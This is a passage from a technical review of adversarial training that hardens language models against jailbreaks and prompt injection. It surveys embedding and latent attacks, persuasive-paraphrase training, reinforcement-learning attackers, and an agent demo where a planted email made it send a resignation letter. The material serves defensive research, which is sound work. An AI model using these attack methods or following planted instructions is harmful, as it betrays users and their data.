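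For Llama3-8B, the comparison doesn't include a model trained against embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show what the latent attacks added. Sheshadri and colleagues trained such a model for Llama2-7B, and there the combination of embedding and latent attacks gave the lowest attack success rates on average. The absolute rates may be too high, because they estimated from a manual check that in some cases most of the answers the judge counted as harmful were not. They also still found prompts that jailbroke the Llama3-8B model. Training with perturbations lowered that model's score on the exam benchmark MMLU by about 2.5 percentage points, but it still answered almost every harmless request.

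A latent attack doesn't need an optimiser. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, record the model's activations on pairs of harmful and harmless requests and take the average difference, which earlier research had linked to refusal. They keep only the dimensions in which the difference varies least from pair to pair, subtract the result from the activations of a harmful request so that it looks harmless inside the model, and train the model to refuse anyway. Because this training can make harmless requests look harmful, they add a separate step that adjusts the activations of borderline requests when the model is in use.

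### Why shifts that match no text might help

The training attack doesn't include the text attacks as special cases. It shifts each embedding by at most 5% to 7.5% of the embedding's size, and most tokens lie much further apart than that, so a model that resists every such shift may still fail when tokens are swapped. GCG also adds tokens, which shifting the existing embeddings can't reproduce exactly.

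CAT's attack and GCG more likely have a common effect further inside the model. Both try to make the model begin with an agreeing answer, and both have to work through the same later layers. If jailbreaks usually succeed by making those layers represent a harmful request as harmless, as Yi and colleagues assume, then training the model to refuse in that internal state should help whatever caused it. This would also explain why protection against PAIR is less reliable. PAIR can change the apparent purpose of the request, and the resulting internal state may then be unlike any that a small shift of the original request produces. Nobody has yet shown that this is what happens.

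A mathematical account exists for a much simpler model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend the 2025 suffix-length theory of Fu and colleagues, with its single layer of linear attention and its prompts made of worked regression examples. They add an embedding matrix that transforms each example before the attention layer. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of all *N* examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the inputs themselves, by up to ρ, in the last *M* examples. The trained model then satisfies

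$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

Here σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so training against shifted embeddings limits the damage from shifted inputs.

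The proof simplifies training much as the earlier theory does and also requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input. The second term doesn't shrink as ε grows, so the bound never approaches zero. Training also determines the singular values, and the theorem doesn't establish how they change with the radius.

For language models, the most serious problem with Fu and Wang's theory is how it treats the input. They point out that a real model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication, applied to a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single one). But there are only as many one-hot vectors as tokens in the vocabulary, while inputs in the theory vary continuously. An attacker in the theory could therefore produce practically any small embedding shift by choosing a suitable input. This means the theory hardly covers shifts that match no possible input, which are the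 ones it needed to explain.

The bound is large when some singular values are very large or the σ<sub>min</sub> term is close to zero, so Fu and Wang add the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss as a penalty. They compared this method, ER-CAT, with CAT on six models, measuring usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of Davinci003. On Vicuna-7B, that rate was 77% originally, 37% after CAT and 65% after ER-CAT. GCG succeeded slightly more often after ER-CAT than after CAT (16.4% against 12.6%), and PAIR twice as often (16.0% against 7.8%). On Llama-2-7B, usefulness was about the same after both methods, and ER-CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rate was 46% after CAT but 30% after ER-CAT, with almost no gain in robustness.

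These results don't show the effect of the penalty alone, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna, but it wouldn't explain the improvement on Llama-2. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty fivefold, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects.

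### Giving more weight to hard examples

CAT and CAPO average the loss over the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the attack still works can disappear among many that the model already refuses. WARDEN, a method that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attack alone and changes the average. It minimises the worst expected loss under any reweighting of the batch that stays within a fixed distance of equal weights. For the measure of distance they use, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst reweighting has a simple form:

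$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the adversarial loss on request *i*, κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ sets how strongly WARDEN favours hard requests. A request whose loss is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight if λ + κ equals 1, but only 1.35 times if λ + κ equals 10. The best-performing version recalculates λ for every batch.

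Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives the average success rate of direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. It compares CAT and CAPO models that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves with models trained by the same methods but with λ recalculated at each step. The last two columns show the share of the 40 harmless commands that each model answered.

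| Model and method | ASR | ASR with WARDEN | Harmless answered | Harmless answered with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

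The gain on Mistral-7B with CAPO is large and has little downside. On Zephyr, the model trained with CAPO and WARDEN refused more than half of the harmless commands, so at least part of its lower attack success rate may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this drop in harmless commands answered, but they do discuss a smaller one on Llama3-8B, where a version that gradually learns λ stopped every attack but answered only 65% of harmless commands.

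WARDEN's improvements over CAT are too small to be sure of. On Llama3-8B, for example, the publicly released CAT model and the one retrained for the comparison differ by five percentage points, which is more than WARDEN's gain on that model. The tests also omit attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, such as PAIR, which CAT handled worst.

With CAPO on Mistral-7B, WARDEN worked much better when λ was learned than when it was fixed. Fixing λ at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, higher than CAPO without reweighting, while learning it from the same starting value gave 36.9%.

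### Attacks without a target answer

All the targeted methods push the model toward prewritten answers, which typically agree and then comply directly. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, program code or answers in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that latent training leaves gaps because its attacks produce so few kinds of harmful behaviour.

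Their attack has no target answer. It learns a set of directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>K</sub>* and adds one of them to the activations of every token in an early layer. For each direction it then measures how far the activations in a later layer move, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. These average movements *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>K</sub>* form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the attack adjusts the directions to maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm satisfies

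$$\|C\|_{*} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only when all the columns are at right angles to one another. To make it large, each direction must therefore have a strong effect that is similar for different requests, and different directions must have different effects. Nothing in the formula mentions harm. In practice the optimised directions often overrode refusals, and separate directions led to role-play, code, foreign-language answers and direct compliance. The outer update trains the model to refuse harmful requests under these directions and to answer harmless ones as the original model did.

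Chen and colleagues compared the method with targeted LAT on three models, using the same LoRA configuration for both. For the attacks, the table shows the average score from StrongREJECT, an automated judge of how harmful an answer is. Lower scores are better. The last row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted LAT | Target-free | Llama-3-8B | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
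|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Few-shot | 18.3 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |

The largest difference is on CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task. Neither targeted LAT nor the method of Hu and colleagues, which trains on diffusion-generated prompts, had much effect on it. Target-free training may do better because its training attack happens to discover coding behaviour. After target-free training, TAP is still the most successful of the seven attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, consistent with the earlier difficulty with attacks that rewrite the request in prose.

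Over-refusal roughly doubled under target-free training compared with the original models, but it rose much more under targeted LAT. The target-free training data included 1,000 prompts from the benchmark that measures over-refusal, separate from the test prompts, and this may have limited the increase.

Chen and colleagues also tried to show that variety causes the improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. They conclude that variety matters and the number of directions doesn't. But they didn't train with 64 similar directions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having more than one direction.

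## Training against written prompts and trained attackers

Models trained only against shifted embeddings often remain weak against prose attacks such as PAIR. One remedy is to train on requests rewritten using a fixed list of persuasion techniques, or by a second model that learns by trial and error which rewrites get past the model being trained.

### Paraphrases with a perturbation on top

MixAT (mixed adversarial training) keeps CAT's losses, harmful requests and embedding attack, but often starts the attack from a different place. Before shifting any embeddings, it replaces the request with a persuasive paraphrase. A request for help with breaking into a database, for instance, might become a polite question about how an ethical hacker would test one. A language model writes the paraphrases with a method called PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), which offers 40 persuasion strategies,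 and MixAT picks among them at random. With *R*(*x*) for the paraphrases of a request *x*, the combined attack can reach any input in the set

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The mixing share α is the probability that a training batch uses paraphrases. The other batches perturb the plain requests, as CAT does. *MixAT* also tests DualAT, a simpler variant that never combines the two attacks. It trains on unperturbed paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in the others.

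The table shows how α affected Zephyr-7B's at-least-one ASR, the share of 40 HarmBench requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded.

| Mixing share α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT | 75% | 22.5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| DualAT | 75% | 47.5% | 65% | 22.5% | 15% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

Even a small share of paraphrases (α) makes a large difference to MixAT. Above α = 0.1, the attack success rate varies without a trend, and each setting had only one training run, so the results don't show that the default of 0.5 works best. The researchers chose it partly because a model rarely trained on plain harmful requests may start to comply with them. At α = 1, plain requests succeeded 7.5% of the time. But that model also answered 94% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared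 with 74% for the default.

DualAT at α = 1 trains only on paraphrases, and GCG still broke that model on 55% of requests. CAT is instead weak against paraphrases, so it makes sense that training on both kinds of attack helps. The researchers attribute MixAT's advantage over DualAT to perturbed paraphrases lying further from the original request than either paraphrasing or perturbation alone could move it. They illustrate this by measuring the similarity between six versions of a single request, which is too small a sample to test the idea.

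Another experiment tested whether the attacks need to be updated as the model trains. The researchers generated all the training attacks once, against the original model, and kept them fixed during training. According to the paper's text, this doubled Zephyr-7B's at-least-one ASR, from 12.5% to 25%, while Llama3-8B's rose from 25% to 52.5%. The paper's detailed results give 15% to 25% and 25% to 55%, a difference of one request per model. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion for Llama3-8B, where attacks succeeded on at least 11 more requests, but the increase for Zephyr-7B is only four or five requests.

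PAP uses the same list of strategies however the target model responds, so freezing the attacks probably mattered mainly because the embedding shifts went out of date. The frozen version still did much better than CAT, which computes new shifts at every step but doesn't use paraphrases. CAT's at-least-one ASR was about 70% on Zephyr-7B and 82.5% on Llama3-8B. In these tests, adding paraphrases helped more than updating the perturbations. The frozen attacks also left Llama3-8B somewhat more useful, with 56% of XSTest requests answered instead of 40%, so part of the difference in robustness may come from milder training overall.

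That 40% is MixAT's main drawback. The original Llama3-8B answered 98% of XSTest prompts, and the CAT version answered 48%. A developer can reduce the effect without retraining by multiplying the LoRA adapters by a constant below 1. On Zephyr-7B, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

MixAT's remaining weakness is GCG. Replacing a tenth of the training samples with GCG prompts, optimised for 100 rounds each, reduced the at-least-one ASR from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 15% on Llama3-8B, but training took several times as long.

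### How a model learns to attack

MixAT uses the same 40 strategies throughout training, however well the model learns to resist them. A trained attacker can drop a strategy that stops working. Embedding attacks improve by following gradients, but gradients can't pass through written text. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each attempt. A typical round goes as follows:

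1. The attacker model receives a request and writes several new versions of it.
2. The defender, the model that the developer wants to harden, answers each version.
3. A judge model scores the answers.
4. An optimiser makes the attacker's more successful prompts more likely and, at the same step or a later one, makes the defender's better answers more likely.

One common way to turn scores into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the others for the same request:

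$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and those with a negative *A<sub>i</sub>* less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, they provide no training signal. When an attacker always fails, the judge's scores therefore don't help it improve, and its prompts don't help train the defender.

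Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used several uncensored models to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025). A Llama-3.1-8B model whose refusals had been removed succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests. Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning, succeeded on 79.5% with a single message and 91% with up to five. The five-message attacker read each reply before writing its next message and received a separate score for every turn. It also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of requests against three models it had not been trained against.

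### Rewards for attacker and defender

Three recent procedures train the defender alongside such an attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvGame, which uses a separate model for each role. AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also uses two models.

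| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reward | Harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and rewrites that keep the original intent | Compliance with harmful requests, evasive answers to harmless ones | Harmful answers that fit the request, and coherent prompts that stay on topic |
| Defender's reward | Harmless answers, and refusing only when the prompt is harmful | Safe alternatives for harmful requests, full answers to harmless ones | Harmless answers under attack, helpful answers to ordinary requests |
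| Judge in training | WildGuard-7B, which assigns yes-or-no labels | A larger open model, which picks the better of two answers | GPT-4.1, which gives scores from 0 to 1 |

Liu and colleagues start from a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. If the judge gives *r*(*a*, *d*) for answer *d* to prompt *a*, with negative values for unsafe answers, the attacker π<sub>*A*</sub> and defender π<sub>*D*</sub> play

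$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

They prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A refusal scores zero, so a defender could guarantee an average of zero by refusing everything, and at equilibrium it must do at least that well. If some prompt gave an average below zero, the attacker could do better by always using that prompt, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

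The theorem defines safety by the judge's score, so it doesn't cover harm that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything would also count as safe. Nobody has shown that training a language model reaches or approaches such an equilibrium, and the real procedure adds rewards and training data that the theorem leaves out. The theorem gives a reason to train both sides, but only experiments can show whether this works.

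Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game because an attacker could win it by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender would then learn little about harmful requests. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

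At each step, the AdvGame attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender gives two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two versions by the answers they produced. The attacker and defender both learn from these preferences with the DPO loss. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons to numerical scores because a judge's scores are hard to keep consistent across answers, and a model can learn to exploit the errors.

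### Keeping the training from collapsing

Like R2D2, all three procedures include harmless requests so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker rewrites these too, making them look suspicious but keeping them harmless. This is a harder test than ordinary harmless requests, which the defender could learn to recognise by their plain style. AdvGRPO doesn't rewrite its harmless requests.

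The attacker can also find shortcuts, such as changing the request into something harmless that the defender will answer, so each procedure checks whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. In AdvGRPO's longer conversations, the attacker often started to answer the harmful request itself, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set its prompt score to zero if the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually indicate an answer. The defender gets no reward for an English request if more than 30% of the letters in its reply are non-Latin, because switching languages could fool the judge.

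Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the attacker is so weak that the defender soon stops nearly every attack, and the scores then vary too little for either model to learn much. They therefore train the attacker alone first, then alternate between the two models, giving one ten updates while the other stays fixed.

AdvGame updates both models at every step and relies on averaging to keep training stable. A running average of each model's past weights, instead of its newest weights, writes the prompts and answers:

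$$\bar{\theta}_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar{\theta}_t + \gamma\,\theta_t$$

Paulus and colleagues report a decay rate γ of 0.95. In this formula, that would give the newest weights 95% of the influence, leaving almost no averaging. "Decay rate" usually means the share that the old average keeps, so the intended setting may be the reverse, with only 5% for the newest weights. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code, because without averaging, the success rate of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak data set rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

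Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO and found it unstable, with worse results than DPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues' GRPO training was stable even when they removed the main additions to their recipe one at a time, so it isn't clear why the two groups' experiences differed. They used different judges and rewards, and either could be responsible.

Keeping the attacks varied is harder. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts used the same tactic. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because the defender learned to stop whichever one became common. But AdvGRPO also trains both sides, and its attacker still settled on a few ways of framing requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that make the choice of individual words less predictable. One helped slightly but was difficult to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy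 unchanged. Because a model can phrase the same trick in many ways, they suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

### What the defender gains

Liu and colleagues compared self-play to reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. They also trained some versions of the model on ordinary chat data. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and the HarmBench column covers prompts prepared in advance with jailbreak methods. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instruction following.

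| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and chat data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and chat data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 37.7% |

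On WildJailbreak, self-play was clearly better than training against fixed attacks. Its advantage was smaller on HarmBench, and it disappeared on DAN when both versions also trained on chat data. Chat data restored the model's ability to follow instructions but made it somewhat less robust.

In Self-RedTeam, both roles write out their reasoning before they act, and neither sees the other's. The table shows little benefit from this on Qwen2.5-14B, where the version without hidden reasoning resisted all three attacks better than the recommended version with chat data and followed instructions about as well. Hidden reasoning mattered much more on Llama3.1-8B, where the model trained without it answered only 53% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 94% for the full method.

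WildGuard was the judge during training and in some of the tests, so the model might have learned only to satisfy its criteria. Liu and colleagues offer good evidence against this. Qwen2.5-7B still improved when they trained it with a judge from another developer and tested it with WildGuard. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B, measured by HarmBench's own classifier, fell from 22% to 11%.

The gains were much smaller against X-Teaming, an attack in which GPT-4o plans a conversation over several messages. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 88% to 80% on the 7B model and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model. The gains may be smaller because Self-RedTeam trains on single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues built strong attackers for longer conversations, but they report results only for defenders trained against single-message attackers.

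AdvGame reports the largest reductions. When Paulus and colleagues ran attacks directly against the trained Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 7% of the time, down from 45% before training, and TAP 10%, down from 49%. GCG still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. They expected this because they designed AdvGame for readable prompts and would leave random-looking strings to a filter. The results were weaker on Llama3.1-8B, where the failure rate on DAN prompts fell only from 49% to 42%, and the model answered just 70% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 99%.

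Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with an attacker that learned the required output format but not how to attack better. The attack success rate was 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for the full method, and 5.1% on HarmBench, compared with 4.7%. Training the attacker therefore helped, but replacing comparisons with individual scores made a larger difference, raising the WildJailbreak rate to 30.8%. Even without learning to attack better, the attacker kept writing new prompts for the defender, which seems to have been enough for most of the gain.

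AdvGRPO gives some evidence that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders. A Qwen2.5-7B defender trained against a 14B attacker failed on 21% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 32% for one trained against a 7B attacker. The defender trained against the 14B attacker also refused more harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the 14B version with and without the initial attacker training, using three random seeds for each. The average WildJailbreak failure rate was 22% with the initial training and 32% without it, but the runs without it had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With that much variation, three runs are too few to establish that the initial training helps, although average results were better with it on all four safety benchmarks.

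All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, but that alone is not enough to rank the procedures. The table gives each group's own measurements before and after training. The AdvGRPO results are for training against its 14B attacker.

| Procedure | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
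| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

The starting model is the same in every row, yet its measured attack success rate on HarmBench ranges from 19% to 32%. Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used each benchmark's recommended classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless listed their own results alongside AdvGame and Self-RedTeam results copied from the AdvGame paper. AdvGame probably did better than Self-RedTeam, because Paulus and colleagues tested both under the same conditions, but its lead over AdvGRPO is uncertain. It is also unclear why the released Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues tested showed no improvement on DAN, when Liu and colleagues report a drop of 17 percentage points.

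### Prompt injection in deployed agents

Developers of commercial systems also train against automated attackers, often to defend agents. An agent carries out tasks for a user, such as sorting email or booking a flight, and reads web pages and messages while doing so. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. The user may never see the attack.

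This changes what the training should reward. A model under a jailbreak attack should refuse the request, but an agent that finds planted instructions should ignore them and continue the user's task, so a fixed refusal like the one in CAT would be the wrong target. The judge also has to examine the agent's actions as well as its text. If the reward covered only resistance to planted instructions, an agent could earn it by abandoning any task that involved an unfamiliar page.

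Rewarding the attacker is also harder. An injection may succeed only after the agent has taken many steps, so most early attempts score zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two research systems, RL-Hammer and AutoInject, that train prompt-injection attackers with GRPO. Between them, the systems give partial credit, use several target models and compare failed attempts with one another, so that the attacker can improve before its first full success.

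*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to find injections that work on the agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is a sensible use of compute, since the agent learns little from attacks it always resists.

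OpenAI says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. In one internal demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and followed its instructions, sending a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says it trained the latest version of the agent directly against such attacks.

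The demonstration is good evidence that the attacker can find serious failures, but it doesn't measure how much the training helped. Measuring that would require the attacker's success rate before the update, after it, and again once the attacker had trained against the updated agent. The last figure matters most because an agent may learn to resist the attacks OpenAI has already found but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. A reader would also need to know how often the updated agent fails at ordinary tasks, particularly when the user wants it to follow instructions on a page.

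OpenAI doesn't expect training to eliminate prompt injection, which it compares to scams and calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a statement that Fortune (2025) quotes. It plans to find new attacks quickly and retrain the agent before criminals use them, so the agent's robustness will depend on how well the automated attacker finds the attacks people will try.

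## What a configuration must record

A configuration is everything a second team needs to produce an equivalent model from the same starting checkpoint. The two models can't be expected to be identical, because training uses random numbers to order the data and to start the attacks. *MixAT* reports three training runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in the random seed. In each run, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of the harmful requests, but the three models answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A second team's model could therefore answer 70% of them and count as equivalent, but a score of 30% would probably mean that the team had trained it differently.

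Others can attack a model once its finished weights are published, but they need the configuration to harden a newer checkpoint in the same way or to work out which part of the procedure helped.

### The checklist

The table covers the procedures described so far, but not every entry applies to all of them. Suffix length, for example, matters only when the training attack adds a suffix.

| Entry | What to write down | Why |
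|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Exact version of the checkpoint; chat template and system prompt | Two chat models built on the same base can respond very differently to the same hardening |
| Perturbation set | Tokens, embeddings or activations; layers and token positions; norm, radius and its unit; suffix length | It fixes which attacks the model trains on |
| Inner attack | Number of steps, step size, restarts, starting point, and when the attack is recomputed | A short or outdated attack may miss the model's current weaknesses |
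| Other models used | Version, prompts, sampling temperature and reward for every attacker, paraphraser and judge | A different judge rewards different behaviour |
| Harmful data | Requests, target answers, refusal text, and any filter | The model may learn the style of the requests instead of the harm in them |
| Harmless data | Data set and its share of each batch | With too little, the model can succeed by refusing everything |
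| Losses | Formulas with their signs, weights, cut-offs, and the loss that preserves ordinary ability | Small changes decide whether the model becomes robust, useless or neither |
| Trained weights | Layers with adapters, their rank and scaling, quantisation, maximum sequence length | They limit what training can change and how much of each example the model sees |
| Optimiser | Learning rate and schedule, batch size, gradient clipping, number of updates | The same attack and loss can give a different model after a longer run |
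| Randomness | Seeds and number of runs | One run doesn't show how far a repeat might differ |
| Stopping and selection | When training ends, how many models the team trained, how it chose one | Picking the best of many runs gives a result that a single repeat is unlikely to match |
| Code | Saved version of the code and its libraries | It can settle what the paper leaves unclear |

The unit of the radius is easy to overlook. CAT's radius for Mistral-7B is 0.05 of the average embedding size, but its step size, 0.0001, has no stated unit. If the step size is an absolute change to each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding, one step moves the embedding a distance of 0.0064, and ten steps move it at most 0.064. In that case, the radius limits the attack only if the average embedding size is below 1.28. Above that, the number of steps sets the limit, and a team that doubled the steps could double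 the attack's reach while reporting the same radius.

The record should include the data set as well as the method used to produce it, because a team that repeats the method will end up with different requests. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, prompted Mistral-7B to write harmful requests, kept those of intermediate length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group. Zephyr-7B then wrote the harmful answers and Llama2-7B wrote the refusals. The wording of the refusals can also affect measurement. CAT trains on one fixed refusal, and Xhonneux and colleagues counted some refusals by looking for the word "Sorry".

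Some procedures depend on models that another company hosts. *MixAT* uses paraphrases from a language model accessed over the internet, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training. The owner can update or withdraw such a model at any time. Saving the model's outputs solves the problem for paraphrases but helps less with a judge, which has to score new answers in every run.

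A configuration should include the chat template because it can change how an adversarially trained model behaves on harmless input. In the *MixAT* tests, the R2D2 model scored 56.1% on MMLU when it received the questions as plain text and 47.8% when it received them inside its chat template. The Zephyr model, which was not adversarially trained, lost less than one percentage point when the template was used.

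Published code may also differ from the paper that describes it. Mazeika and colleagues describe R2D2 as attacking eight prompts per update, but Xhonneux and colleagues count 32 in one saved version of its public code. A team that had only the paper would attack a quarter as many prompts per update as that version does.

### Which settings change the result

A long list of settings is easier to justify if the settings affect the results. Several groups have varied one or two settings at a time, usually with a single training run per value.

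**Radius and β in CAPO.** Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma-2B models with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3 and values of β between 0 and 0.5. The results ranged from robust models with no remaining usefulness to models slightly less robust than the original. The effect of β follows from CAPO's loss, which aims to multiply the odds of a refusal over the harmful target by

$$e^{1/(2\beta)}$$

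With β at 0.5, the target odds are 2.7 times those in the original model. At 0.25 the factor is 7.4, and at 0.05 it would be about 22,000. As β rose across its range, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, which means the attack could produce the harmful target much more easily. The MMLU score rose from about 25%, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions, to 38%. The lowest β can't have been exactly zero because the formula is undefined there, although the stated range implies that it was.

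**Length of training.** *MixAT* trains for two epochs, or passes over the data, and CAT for five. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Zephyr-7B model trained with *MixAT* scored 81.4% and the retrained CAT model 78.2%. This gap probably comes from the length of training rather than from mixing in paraphrases, because CAT scored 81.5% when the researchers trained it for only two epochs. The shorter run made CAT slightly easier to attack, raising its at-least-one ASR from 67.5% to 75%, a difference of only three requests.

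**Mixing share.** Even a small share of paraphrases makes *MixAT* much more robust, so a record without this setting would be of little use. Its effect on harmless requests is harder to judge. Between mixing shares of 0.1 and 1, the percentage of XSTest requests answered ranged from 41% to 94%, with no steady trend. Changing only the seed moved this score by 26 percentage points, so the mixing share may not explain much of the variation.

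**Adapter scaling.** The *MixAT* researchers scaled their trained adapters by a constant λ. With *W*<sub>0</sub> for the original weights and *A* and *B* for an adapter's two matrices, the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB$$

The LoRA adapter's scaling constant, λ, was tested at values from 0, which restores the original model, to 1.5. Attack success fell as λ rose, faster for *MixAT* than for CAT, but above 1 both models began refusing so many requests that they lost much of their usefulness. One training run can therefore yield several different models. LoRA software usually applies its own scaling constant, which depends on the adapter's rank, so a second team needs both constants to reproduce a particular model.

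**Quantisation.** *MixAT* and CAT normally train and run the model with 4-bit weights. The researchers also trained Zephyr-7B without quantisation and tested the result both ways:

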